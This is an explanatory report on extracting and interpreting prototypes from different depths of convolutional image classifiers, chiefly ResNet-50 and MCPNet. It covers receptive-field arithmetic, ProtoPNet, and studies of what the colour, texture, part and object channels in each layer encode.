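# Prototypes from different layers of a convolutional image classifier: extracting, reading and testing them

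## Background: layers, receptive fields and prototypes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, for example one of 200 bird species. Convolutional neural networks, for years the standard design for this task, pass the picture through a series of layers, each of which turns one stack of number grids into another. The network outputs a score for each class, but the scores don't show which features of the picture produced them. Prototypes are one way to explain the scores. A prototype is a reference pattern that the program compares with parts of the picture, and people can inspect it by looking at the image regions that match it best. The explanation has the form "this part of the picture resembles that pattern, and the pattern counts towards this class". Most prototype methods take their patterns from the last convolutional layer. Others take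 them from several depths, and the reported prototypes show colours in shallow layers and object parts or whole animals in deep ones. The arithmetic of the layers explains why depth makes a difference.

### From pixels to feature maps

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, typically 3 by 3, that slide across the incoming grids. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. A simple non-linear step usually follows, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Each filter produces one new grid, called a channel, and all the channels of a layer together form its feature map. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, a high value in its channel marks the same kind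 of local pattern anywhere in the picture.

During training, an optimiser repeatedly runs labelled pictures through the network and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the classification error. Because nobody sets these weights by hand, researchers have to find out afterwards what pattern a given channel has ended up with.

A layer whose filters move two positions at a time (a stride of two) produces a grid half as wide and half as high as its input. Designers usually add channels at the same point, so the network keeps less detail about where something is but can record more kinds of features.

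This report uses ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers of trained weights, as its example throughout. The first layer applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 with a stride of two, which gives a grid of 112 positions a side. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 window, again with a stride of two, which leaves 56 positions a side. Four stages follow, with three, four, six and three blocks. Each block has a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3 by 3 convolution, and another 1 by 1 convolution that raises the number again. A skip connection adds the block's input to its output. The neural network library PyTorch names the stages layer1 to layer4. *MCPNet* (Wang, Wang and Chiu, 2024), the prototype classifier that is the main case here, takes its prototypes from the outputs of these four stages, according to the paper's supplement, so its "layer 1" is a stage of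 three blocks.

| Stage | Blocks | Grid | Channels | Pixels between neighbouring positions | Receptive field, torchvision layout | Receptive field, original layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 4 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 | 91 | 99 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 | 267 | 291 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 | 427 | 483 |

Each stage has a quarter as many grid positions as the one before and twice as many channels, so its feature map is half the size. The map shrinks from about 803,000 numbers at stage 1 to about 100,000 at stage 4. An ordinary ResNet-50 then averages each of the 2,048 stage 4 channels over its 49 positions and feeds the averages to a fully connected layer, which has one weight for every pair of channel and class. Stages 1 to 3 affect the classification only through stage 4, because the final layer has no other input.

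### How much of the picture one position covers

The receptive field of a position in a feature map is the region of the input picture that can affect its value. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a closed formula for its width r in a network with a single path from input to output:

r = 1 + Σ (k − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

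The sum runs over the layers, and k is the width of each layer's filter. The product of earlier strides, called the current stride here, is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions of the layer's input. A 1 by 1 filter adds nothing because k − 1 = 0, while a 3 by 3 filter adds twice the current stride.

The widths in the table follow from that rule. The opening 7 by 7 filter works on the pixels themselves, so r = 1 + 6 = 7, and its stride makes the current stride 2. The pooling window adds 2 × 2 = 4, which gives r = 11, and raises the current stride to 4. Stage 1 has three 3 by 3 filters that each add 8, so r = 11 + 24 = 35. From stage 2 on, the widths depend on where each stage puts its stride of two. Torchvision, the image library that accompanies PyTorch, puts it in the 3 by 3 filter of the first block. In stage 2, that filter still works on the finer grid and adds 8.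 The current stride then becomes 8, and the remaining three filters add 16 each, so r = 35 + 8 + 48 = 91. Stage 3 adds 16 once and 32 five times, which gives r = 267. Stage 4 adds 32 once and 64 twice, which gives r = 427.

The original ResNet layout puts the stride in the 1 by 1 filter at the start of a stage, so all the 3 by 3 filters in that stage work on the coarser grid. The same sum then gives receptive fields of 35, 99, 291 and 483 pixels. The *receptive field* software library, which accompanies the article by Araujo and colleagues, also lists 483 pixels for its version of ResNet-50.

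A ResNet has many paths from input to output because the signal at each block can go through the filters or along the skip connection. Araujo, Norris and Sim note that as long as the fields of all paths share a centre, the receptive field is that of the widest path, which is the one calculated above. The narrowest path in ResNet-50 takes every skip connection, so it passes through no 3 by 3 filter after the pooling step and its field stays at 11 pixels all the way to stage 4. Even the deepest feature map therefore contains a contribution from very small regions of the image.

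These widths limit what a shallow prototype can match. At stage 1, one position covers 35 of 224 pixels in each direction, or about 2.4 percent of the picture's area. If an animal's head fills the picture, a stage 1 position can cover only part of it, such as a patch of fur, a stretch of outline or perhaps an eye. Because the limit is in pixels, a distant bird 30 pixels long fits entirely inside the field. At stage 2, the field is 91 pixels wide and covers about a sixth of the picture's area.

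From stage 3 on, the theoretical field is wider than the picture, but not every position's field covers the whole picture. At stage 3 in the torchvision layout, the fields are centred at pixels 0, 16, 32 and so on, and each field of 267 pixels reaches 133 pixels to either side. Only nine of the 196 positions, near the middle, cover the picture from edge to edge. The field of a corner position ends a little past halfway across the picture, and the rest of it lies outside the picture. At stage 4, 36 of the 49 positions cover the whole picture.

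### The effective receptive field

Pixels inside the receptive field do not all influence the output equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's influence by a partial derivative, which is how much the value at one output position changes when the pixel changes slightly. They call the region where this influence is more than negligible the effective receptive field, and they found that it is much smaller than the theoretical receptive field.

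Pixels near the middle of the field have more influence because they have more routes to the output. In a stack of layers with equal weights, a pixel's influence is proportional to the number of these routes. For example, in one dimension, with ten layers of filters two positions wide, a pixel at the edge of the field has one route to the output and the pixel in the middle has 252. These counts are binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as layers are added. Luo and colleagues extend the result to random weights and, with further assumptions, to networks with the usual non-linear step. The spread of the curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers. For filters of width 3 with equal weights, 20 layers have a theoretical field of 41 pixels and a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels. With 80 layers, the field grows to 161 pixels, but the standard deviation only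 doubles.

Their measurements on trained networks also show an effective field smaller than the theoretical one. In a ResNet with 16 residual blocks, which they trained to label every region of street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and nearly 150 after. A second ResNet, trained to classify 32-by-32-pixel pictures, had a theoretical field of 74 pixels, more than twice the width of the picture, but its effective field still did not fill the picture after training. According to their analysis, skip connections narrow the effective field further, which is consistent with the 11-pixel path described above.

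Neither network is ResNet-50, and the ratio surely varies with architecture and task. If the street-scene network's 30 percent held for ResNet-50, a position at stage 4 would depend mainly on a disc about 130 pixels across. In many photographs, that disc could hold a head or a torso, but it could hold the whole animal only when the animal is fairly small in the frame. The theoretical field therefore shows which pixels cannot affect a deep position, but is a poor guide to which ones it depends on.

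### Prototypes: the example of ProtoPNet

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, on which most later prototype classifiers build. It begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary classifier, which turn a 224-pixel picture into a final 7 by 7 grid. Two extra layers of 1 by 1 filters turn each grid position into a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The prototypes are vectors of the same length. There are ten for each class, or 2,000 for a set of 200 bird species.

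For each prototype the network calculates the squared distance d² to the vector at every one of the 49 positions and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the match is perfect. The similarity is high when the vectors nearly coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 values, so the position of the match in the picture does not affect the score. In one illustration, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for that sparrow's head and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

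In the last step, the network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the similarities, in which the prototypes of the class itself count positively. In the paper's example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototypical head of that species, and its wing has a similarity of 4.392 to a prototypical wing. Both values count toward the score for that species, along with the similarities to its other prototypes. The network computes a score for every species in the same way and picks the species with the highest one.

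Training has three steps. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, minimising the classification error and two further terms. One term pulls some patch of every training picture towards a prototype of its own class, and the other pushes the patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The second step replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training pictures of its class. The prototype can then be shown, because it is the vector of a known place in a known photograph. A rectangle marks it there, drawn around the pixels where the photograph's similarity map is in its top five percent. The third step re-tunes the weights of the sum and pushes those between a prototype and other classes towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "it is this species because it is not that one".

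On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same convolutional network with an ordinary final layer, and it was more accurate with two of the six networks.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes the same sequence as common to the part-prototype models it compares: a feature map, one similarity map per prototype, the highest value in each similarity map, and a class score. ProtoPNet and most of its descendants use only the last feature map.

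### Kinds of prototype and kinds of explanation

ProtoPNet's vectors are part prototypes, meaning that each belongs to a local image patch. MCPNet uses concept prototypes instead. Wang and colleagues divide the channels of a stage into groups and, for each group, take the main direction in which its values vary across all positions in all training images. This direction need not equal any single patch and is not assigned to a class. People can view it only indirectly, through the images that match it most strongly. Sharing between classes does not by itself distinguish the two types, because some part-prototype models, such as ProtoPool (one of the three that Schlinge and colleagues evaluate), also draw on a common pool.

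Researchers use "prototype" loosely. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) say that "prototype" strictly refers to a whole object and "prototypical part" to a piece of one, but they use "prototypes" for both.

Explanations also differ in whether they are part of the classifier's computation. ProtoPNet computes its class scores from similarities to prototypes, so its explanation is built in. A post hoc explanation is derived from a classifier that has already been trained. Examples include heat maps of influential pixels and CRAFT, which decomposes a trained network's feature map into concepts. Chen and colleagues object that patterns found afterwards, by checking what activates a filter, take no part in the model's computation and so need not be faithful to its decisions. Elhadri and colleagues make the stronger claim that post hoc methods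 only approximate a model and are never perfectly faithful to it.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) describes an especially simple classifier with a built-in explanation. It cuts a chest X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each patch separately with the same network, and averages the scores. We therefore know exactly how much each patch contributed to the diagnosis, but what inside the patch produced its score is as obscure as in any other network. ProtoPNet has the same limit one step further into the network. Its sum can be inspected, but the vectors that enter the sum come out of dozens of convolutions that nobody has explained.

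Elhadri and colleagues list as an open problem in the field that a match between patch and prototype does not reveal whether shape, colour or texture caused it. When a network matches two heads, for example, it may be responding only to the red in both. So even an explanation that is built into the network and describes its arithmetic correctly can mislead readers about what the network responded to.

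### The datasets

Three collections of labelled photographs recur in this research. CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species, many of which differ only in details of plumage or bill. It also records the location of body parts, which helps in checking part prototypes. AWA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) has 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes describing each kind. Schlinge and colleagues count 49 of these attributes as visible. Caltech101 is the most varied, with 9,146 pictures in 101 categories of roughly 40 to 800 pictures each. MCPNet trains on the class labels of all three without using the attributes.

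### The case for several depths

Wang and colleagues argue that explanations from the last feature map reveal only part of how a classifier reaches its decision. They write that without insight into low-level and mid-level features, explanations are "neither fully faithful nor useful". The slides for their conference talk, Chiu, Wang and Wang, *MCPNet*, use the example of an apple, which a person can recognise for reasons as different as its red colour, brown stem and heart-like shape. The paper uses a photograph of a bobcat. PIP-Net, a part-prototype model that works on the last layer, misclassified the animal as a fox. MCPNet classified it correctly, from responses described in the paper with phrases such as "brown color", "dapple" and "bobcat". *MCPNet++* (2026), which presents a successor model by the same three authors, gives a similar example of a picture with high responses to the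 deep-level concepts of both grizzly bear and buffalo, where the low-level responses distinguish the two animals.

In the papers' tables, "multi-scale" refers to different depths of a single network, which receives the picture once, at one size. Elsewhere in image processing, the term often means running a program on several resized copies of a picture. The two senses are related because deeper positions have wider receptive fields, but a deep prototype also has more processing steps behind it than a shallow one. Both built-in and post hoc methods can use several depths. For example, the comparison table for MCPNet++ includes VCC, a post hoc method that works on several levels.

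The argument combines two separate complaints. ProtoPNet's explanation covers every step of the decision from the last feature map to the answer, because the class scores depend only on the similarities. But it leaves out how the vectors in that map were produced. A colour in the photograph can reach stage 4 through the earlier stages and help decide a match that looks to a person like a match between heads. The gap Wang and colleagues point to is therefore real, but in a network of this kind it concerns what the prototypes mean. Adding prototypes from stage 1 would describe information available to the later layers without showing that they used it.

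MCPNet drops the fully connected layer and assigns an image to the class whose typical responses, across all four stages, are most similar to the image's own. A colour prototype at stage 1 therefore contributes directly to the decision. The bobcat and buffalo examples are weak evidence of how much it contributes, because the authors chose them.

Shallow prototypes have one advantage in that their small receptive fields rule out some explanations of a match without any experiment. At stage 1 of ResNet-50, the field is 35 pixels wide, so a match cannot depend on the whole shape of a larger object. At stage 4, the field includes the shape of the bird's head, the colour of its plumage and the branch behind it, so a match could depend on any of them.

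## What each depth tends to encode

The receptive field limits what a prototype can match. Within that limit, training determines which patterns a layer's channels respond to, and researchers have studied this for over a decade with methods that don't involve prototypes. The usual summary of their results is that shallow layers encode colours and textures, higher layers encode object parts, and layers near the output encode whole objects. This pattern holds on average over many channels, but single channels depart from it so often that depth alone is weak evidence that a prototype represents a colour or an object.

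*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014), an early and often-cited paper, traced the activity of single filters back to the pixels and examined the resulting patterns. The first layers responded to corners and to junctions of edges or colours, and higher layers to more complex structures. Some filters seemed to respond to object parts. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) object that the impression of filters responding to parts came from casual inspection of a few images. They and several other groups used counts instead.

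### Three meanings of "encode"

A statement such as "stage 1 encodes colour" can mean that someone could work out an object's colour from the numbers in that layer. It can also mean that one channel, or one direction in the space of channels, carries the information, for example with a value that is high for red things and low for everything else. Or it can mean that the classifier uses the information and would give different answers without it. These claims need separate measurements, because a layer can contain colour information that no single channel carries, and the classifier may not use information that is present.

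Probes test whether a layer's values contain information about a concept. For a method called TCAV, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. They recorded a layer's values for both sets and trained a linear classifier, which is a weighted sum with a cut-off, to tell the sets apart. The classifier's accuracy on new pictures indicates how easily the concept can be read from that layer. They applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers of the time.

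Network Dissection measures whether single channels carry a concept. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of pictures called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts that include 11 colours, 47 textures, 234 object parts and 584 objects. Most labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept, while texture labels apply to a whole picture. For each channel, the method finds the value that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all pictures. It enlarges the channel's grid to the size of the picture, marks the region above that value, and compares this region with the labelled region of every concept:

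IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

The sums run over the whole collection. IoU stands for intersection over union, and a channel counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 percent of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

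The same team showed that a layer can contain information that no single channel carries on its own. They trained AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), to recognise kinds of places, then replaced the 256 channels in conv5 with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information because it can be reversed. Yet the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80 percent. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also retrained the later layers of such a network on rotated values. It reached 51.7 percent accuracy, against 51.9 percent after the same retraining on the original channels.

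Concept prototypes in MCPNet are directions across a group of 32 channels. Counts of single-channel detectors are therefore only an approximate guide to them.

Zhou and colleagues report channel counts for every layer of an AlexNet trained to distinguish 205 kinds of places. Human raters looked at the image patches that activate each channel most and confirmed or rejected a short description of them. The table shows how many channels had a confirmed description of each type, with the share of the layer's channels in brackets. It omits the remaining confirmed descriptions, which were of materials and scenes.

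| Layer | Channels | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | No confirmed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 36 (38%) | 19 (20%) | 0 | 2 (2%) | 39 (41%) |
| conv2 | 256 | 45 (18%) | 53 (21%) | 0 | 22 (9%) | 130 (51%) |
| conv3 | 384 | 44 (11%) | 64 (17%) | 13 (3%) | 109 (28%) | 137 (36%) |
| conv4 | 384 | 19 (5%) | 72 (19%) | 17 (4%) | 127 (33%) | 126 (33%) |
| conv5 | 256 | 12 (5%) | 23 (9%) | 16 (6%) | 114 (45%) | 62 (24%) |

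### Colour

In these counts, the share of channels with a colour description falls from more than a third in conv1 to one in twenty in conv5. But Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, still found channels that matched eight of the eleven colour names when they dissected the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained to recognise 365 kinds of places.

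The automatic method probably misses some colour detectors. In the original version, a channel marks only 0.5 percent of all positions, so its IoU with a colour that covers a fraction c of all pixels cannot exceed 0.005/c. If c is above 12.5 percent, the IoU stays below the 0.04 needed to count as a detector, however selective the channel is. Only eleven colour names cover every pixel, so a common colour such as grey or brown could easily exceed that share.

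The most direct evidence on ResNet-50 comes from Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra (2021), in *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet*. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes and gathered 100 pictures of clothing for each of ten colours and each of ten textures, including striped, leopard, argyle and paisley. For each picture, they averaged every channel over the grid, found the five pictures with the most similar averages, and predicted the label from those five. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. They call the first convolution "block 1", so their blocks 2 to 5 are stages 1 to 4.

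| Layer of ResNet-50 | Colour correct | Texture correct |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 90.0% | 58.7% |
| Stage 1 | 93.7% | 82.6% |
| Stage 2 | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Stage 3 | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| Stage 4 | 78.4% | 92.5% |

Colour is easiest to read at stage 1, though accuracy there is only 0.8 percentage points higher than at stage 2. Accuracy falls to 78 percent at stage 4, which is still far above chance.

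Kim and colleagues' colour probes, by contrast, stayed accurate at every layer. The two results could both hold if deep layers encode colour in only a few channels. A linear probe can give those channels a large weight and almost ignore the rest, but the nearest-neighbour test weights all 2,048 channels of stage 4 equally, so differences in pattern or type of garment can outweigh a difference in colour. The networks also differ, which may explain part of the gap.

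The way a prototype method compares vectors determines which of these behaviours it shows. ProtoPNet uses distance, like the nearest-neighbour test, but it first passes the feature map through two trainable layers. These layers could give colour more weight if colour helps to tell the classes apart, as it often does for bird species.

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2019) scored how selective single neurons are. According to Baloian and colleagues, the scores showed very high selectivity for colour in shallow layers, while neurons in deeper layers mostly specialised in complex features related to the classes. The colour channels at the end of AlexNet and VGG-16 are consistent with this summary because they are a minority. If the best matches of a stage 4 prototype share only their colour, the prototype may well belong to that minority.

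What a network learns about colour also depends on its task. Zhou and colleagues dissected a network that had learned to add colour to greyscale images. It had almost no colour detectors, because its input never contained colour.

### Texture

In ResNet-50, texture becomes identifiable later than colour, contrary to the ladder, which places both at the bottom. After the first convolution, the nearest-neighbour test identifies the texture in only 59 percent of the pictures. The figure rises to 83 percent at stage 1 and stays above 91 percent from stage 2 to the end of the network. It is highest at stage 3, but the lead over stage 4 is 14 pictures in a thousand, which is too small to establish where the peak is. One likely reason texture appears later is that an argyle or paisley pattern repeats over distances that a 35-pixel window may not span.

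In AlexNet, conv4 has the most texture channels, but conv3 and conv4 also have the most channels overall. Texture channels make up 17 to 21 percent of each layer from conv1 to conv4, then drop to 9 percent in conv5. Texture prototypes are therefore likely at every depth.

Texture is also the hardest of the four categories to name reliably. In conv5, raters accepted the label from Network Dissection for 75 percent of the object channels but only 39 percent of the texture channels. Some disagreements concern the category itself. For one channel in conv4, raters wrote "windows" while the best-matching label in Broden was "chequered". For another, they wrote "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk". Both names fit the same patches, because a façade with rows of windows is chequered and a crosswalk consists of parallel lines. Telling which name is right requires pictures that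 contain only the pattern or only the object.

A network's training can matter as much as the layer in determining how much texture appears in its deep prototypes. Zhou and colleagues examined networks trained without human labels, for example by solving puzzles made from pictures or predicting the order of video frames. Even in the last convolutional layer, these networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. An AlexNet trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of the network's values during training, also had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard version.

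### Parts

Part prototypes are based on the assumption that the last convolutional layers respond to parts such as heads and wings. Simon and Rodner (2015) applied this idea in *Neural Activation Constellations*, before ProtoPNet existed. They show a channel in the last convolutional layer that responds to the heads of both birds and dogs. They treated each channel as a possible part detector, kept those that responded at consistent places relative to one another, and classified birds from the image regions these channels located. On CUB-200-2011, their method outperformed earlier methods that didn't use marked parts or bounding boxes. Some channels must therefore locate parts well enough to be useful, but the result doesn't show how many.

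Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured how well channels detect object parts in an AlexNet trained to locate and name objects in pictures. Their labels came from PASCAL-Part, in which people had outlined the parts of objects, and covered 105 kinds of part from 16 kinds of object. They treated each local peak in a channel's map as a detection, drew a box for it, and counted it as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.4. They scored each channel by average precision, which is high when a channel finds most instances of a part with few false alarms. They also used a search algorithm to find the combination of channels that detected each part best.

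| Average precision in AlexNet (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single channel, mean of 105 parts | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| Best combination, mean of 105 parts | 9.6 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| Head of a person, best single channel | 6.6 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 58.2 |
| Wheel of a bicycle, best single channel | 14.2 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
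| Eye of a cat, best single channel | 0.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

The averages rise with depth, as expected from the ladder, but stay low. Even with the best combinations in layer 5, only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision above 30 percent. The researchers also made the test easier by looking only inside the box around each object, using pictures the network had seen in training, and training a correction that moved and resized each detection to fit the part. Without the correction, the mean for single channels in layer 5 fell from 19.0 to 6.1.

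The correction also makes the shallow layers look better than they are. It raises the average precision with which a channel in layer 1 detects a cow's torso from zero to 43 percent. A torso fills much of the box around a cow, so a rectangle of typical size and position is often right whatever the channel responds to. Only the increase in precision from layer to layer gives much information about how well channels detect parts.

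Large parts did better than small ones, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and average precision. The exceptions were small parts that are distinctive for their object, such as wheels and human heads. The best detectors for a cat's eye are in layers 2 and 3, and the score drops by more than half in later layers, so the middle layers are also worth checking for prototypes of small details such as eyes.

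How well a layer encodes parts also depends on the task the network was trained for. For layers 3, 4 and 5, the best combinations scored 20.0, 21.5 and 23.2 in an AlexNet trained to classify objects. In one trained to classify places, they scored 17.5, 17.6 and 18.1, so depth hardly mattered. In the VGG-16 trained on places, the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues found that the number of kinds of part with a matching channel fell slightly, from 25 in the third-to-last convolutional layer to 22 in the last, while the number of object classes rose from 28 to 51.

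In a separate experiment, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took each of the 256 channels in layer 5 and, for each of the 16 kinds of object, showed an annotator the ten pictures of that object with the strongest responses. The annotator judged whether the highlighted areas covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten. On average, 7 percent of the channels matched a part of the object, 3 percent matched a background such as grass, and 10 percent matched something else, often a colour, a texture or a piece of a part. About 78 percent matched nothing the annotator could identify. One channel responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

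This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose raters confirmed a description for 76 percent of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. I think the two results differ mostly because they measure different things. A channel for dog faces is easy to describe from the patches that activate it most across all images, but it has no consistent target in pictures of cars. The networks had also learned different tasks.

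### Whole objects

Objects best fit the expected progression with depth. In the AlexNet trained on places, the share of channels with an object description rises at every layer, from 2 percent in conv1 to 45 percent in conv5. The two such channels in conv1 are doubtful, because a position there covers only 11 by 11 pixels and a second group of raters accepted the descriptions only half the time. Zhou and colleagues also dissected selected layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of each. The accuracy of Kim and colleagues' probes for objects also increased with depth.

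Late layers can detect objects that were never labelled in training. The VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of places had labels such as "airfield" and "hangar" but none for aeroplanes, yet channel 150 of its last convolutional layer matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9 percent. Bau and colleagues then applied the channel to ImageNet, where two of the 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. A threshold on the channel's highest value separated those two classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent (the average of the accuracy on aeroplanes and the accuracy on everything else).

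*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?* (2020) examines whether such a channel deserves to be called an object detector. One reason for doubt is that only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. Suppose channel 150 is right 85.6 percent of the time on both aeroplanes and other pictures, and take one picture from each class. About 1.7 of the 2 aeroplanes and about 144 of the 998 other pictures would pass the threshold, so only about one in 85 of the pictures above it would show an aeroplane. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more aeroplanes. The channel can still be useful as one of 512 inputs to the later layers, but its value alone is weak evidence that an aeroplane is there.

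False alarms are rarest among the strongest matches, so looking only at those hides this problem. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found the same effect with parts. Annotators who saw the top ten pictures judged that 59 of the parts labelled in PASCAL-Part had a matching channel, but only 34 passed the test on the whole collection.

Some object channels respond to a mixture of object and appearance. One channel in GoogLeNet responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on objects and then retrained them on places. During retraining, a channel that had responded to white dogs became a waterfall detector, with "white" among its best-matching labels partway through. Of the 256 channels in conv5, 139 kept their concept. Among the 117 that changed, the old and new concepts were similar in shape for 47, in texture for 31, in colour for 18 and in type of object for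 only 13. The object a channel is named after thus often shares simpler visual properties with whatever the channel responded to before, which matters for any prototype classifier that starts from a network trained on ImageNet.

### What the classifier uses

These counts don't measure whether a channel affects the network's answer. To test this, Bau and colleagues set channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to zero, without retraining, and measured how accurately the network could still tell one kind of place from all others. Guessing would score 50 percent. For ski resorts, the intact network scored 81.4 percent. Removing the four most important channels, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced this to 64.0 percent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5 percent. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7 percent.

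The pattern held on average across all 365 kinds of places. Removing the 20 channels most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues obtained a similar result for objects. They set each of the 256 channels in layer 5 of AlexNet to zero in turn and recorded the drop in the class score. An average of nine channels stood out for a given class. Removing those nine together lowered the average score, initially 69.2, by 48.6, while removing all the others lowered it by 28.8. About 40 percent of the important channels matched a semantic part, compared with 7 percent of all channels. About a third of the important channels matched something else, such as a piece of a part or a group of parts, and 18 percent matched nothing that the annotators could name.

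The experiments show that the network relies on the channel that matches snow. But setting a channel to zero removes its whole response, so the network could also rely on that channel's response to other white surfaces. The experiments cover only the last convolutional layer.

TCAV tests a concept's influence at any layer. The vector perpendicular to the boundary of a linear probe points from the random pictures towards the concept. Kim and colleagues calculated how the score of a class changes when the layer's values move a little in that direction:

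S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's values for picture x, h is the class score computed from those values, and v is the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive. It depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny but consistently positive effect can reach 100 percent. For zebras, the striped concept already had an influence in earlier layers.

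Training also produces a vector when the "concept" is just a random set of pictures, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with different random pictures and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 50 percent. This removed a spurious result in one layer of GoogLeNet, where dots had seemed important for zebras.

To have a case where they could check the answer, they also wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, the networks relied more on the image than on the caption, even where the caption had always been correct in training. For cucumbers, the balance depended on how reliable the captions had been. Both classes had captions in their training pictures, so finding a caption there would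 not have shown how much the classifier used it.

Researchers have also long disputed whether networks use texture or shape to classify images. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed people and ImageNet-trained networks pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The networks mostly named the object that matched the surface, while people mostly named the one that matched the outline. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such pictures force a choice between two cues and cannot show how much a network depends on either. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape.

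The later design measures reliance better because it doesn't set one cue against another. But both experiments test only the final answer, so neither shows what a given layer contributes. A stage 4 prototype called "head" could still depend, for example, on the texture of the plumage or on a short stretch of outline such as the curve of the bill.

### What to expect at each stage

Most of these measurements are from 2014 to 2021 and concern networks that are now mainly of historical interest, but a recent study of vision transformers supports the general order. Every position in a vision transformer can use information from the whole image from the first layer, so receptive fields do not force the network to start with small patterns. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled the neurons of such networks layer by layer and still found mostly colours and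 textures in early layers and more specific classes, including objects and animals, in later ones. Narrow receptive fields therefore can't be the only reason for this order.

In the table below, only the colour and texture entries are based on direct measurements of ResNet-50. The entries on parts and objects are based on results from AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, whose layers do not correspond exactly to ResNet-50's four stages.

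| Stage of ResNet-50 | Usual content | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colours, edges and simple textures | Larger repeating patterns are harder to read here than at any later stage |
| 2 | Colours, most textures and some small parts | A few channels already match objects; small details such as eyes can be clearer here than in deeper layers |
| 3 | Textures, parts and many objects | Colour is still easy to read; networks trained on places gain few parts with depth |
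| 4 | Objects, scenes and large or distinctive parts | Some channels match only a colour or texture; many respond to mixtures or to nothing with an obvious name |

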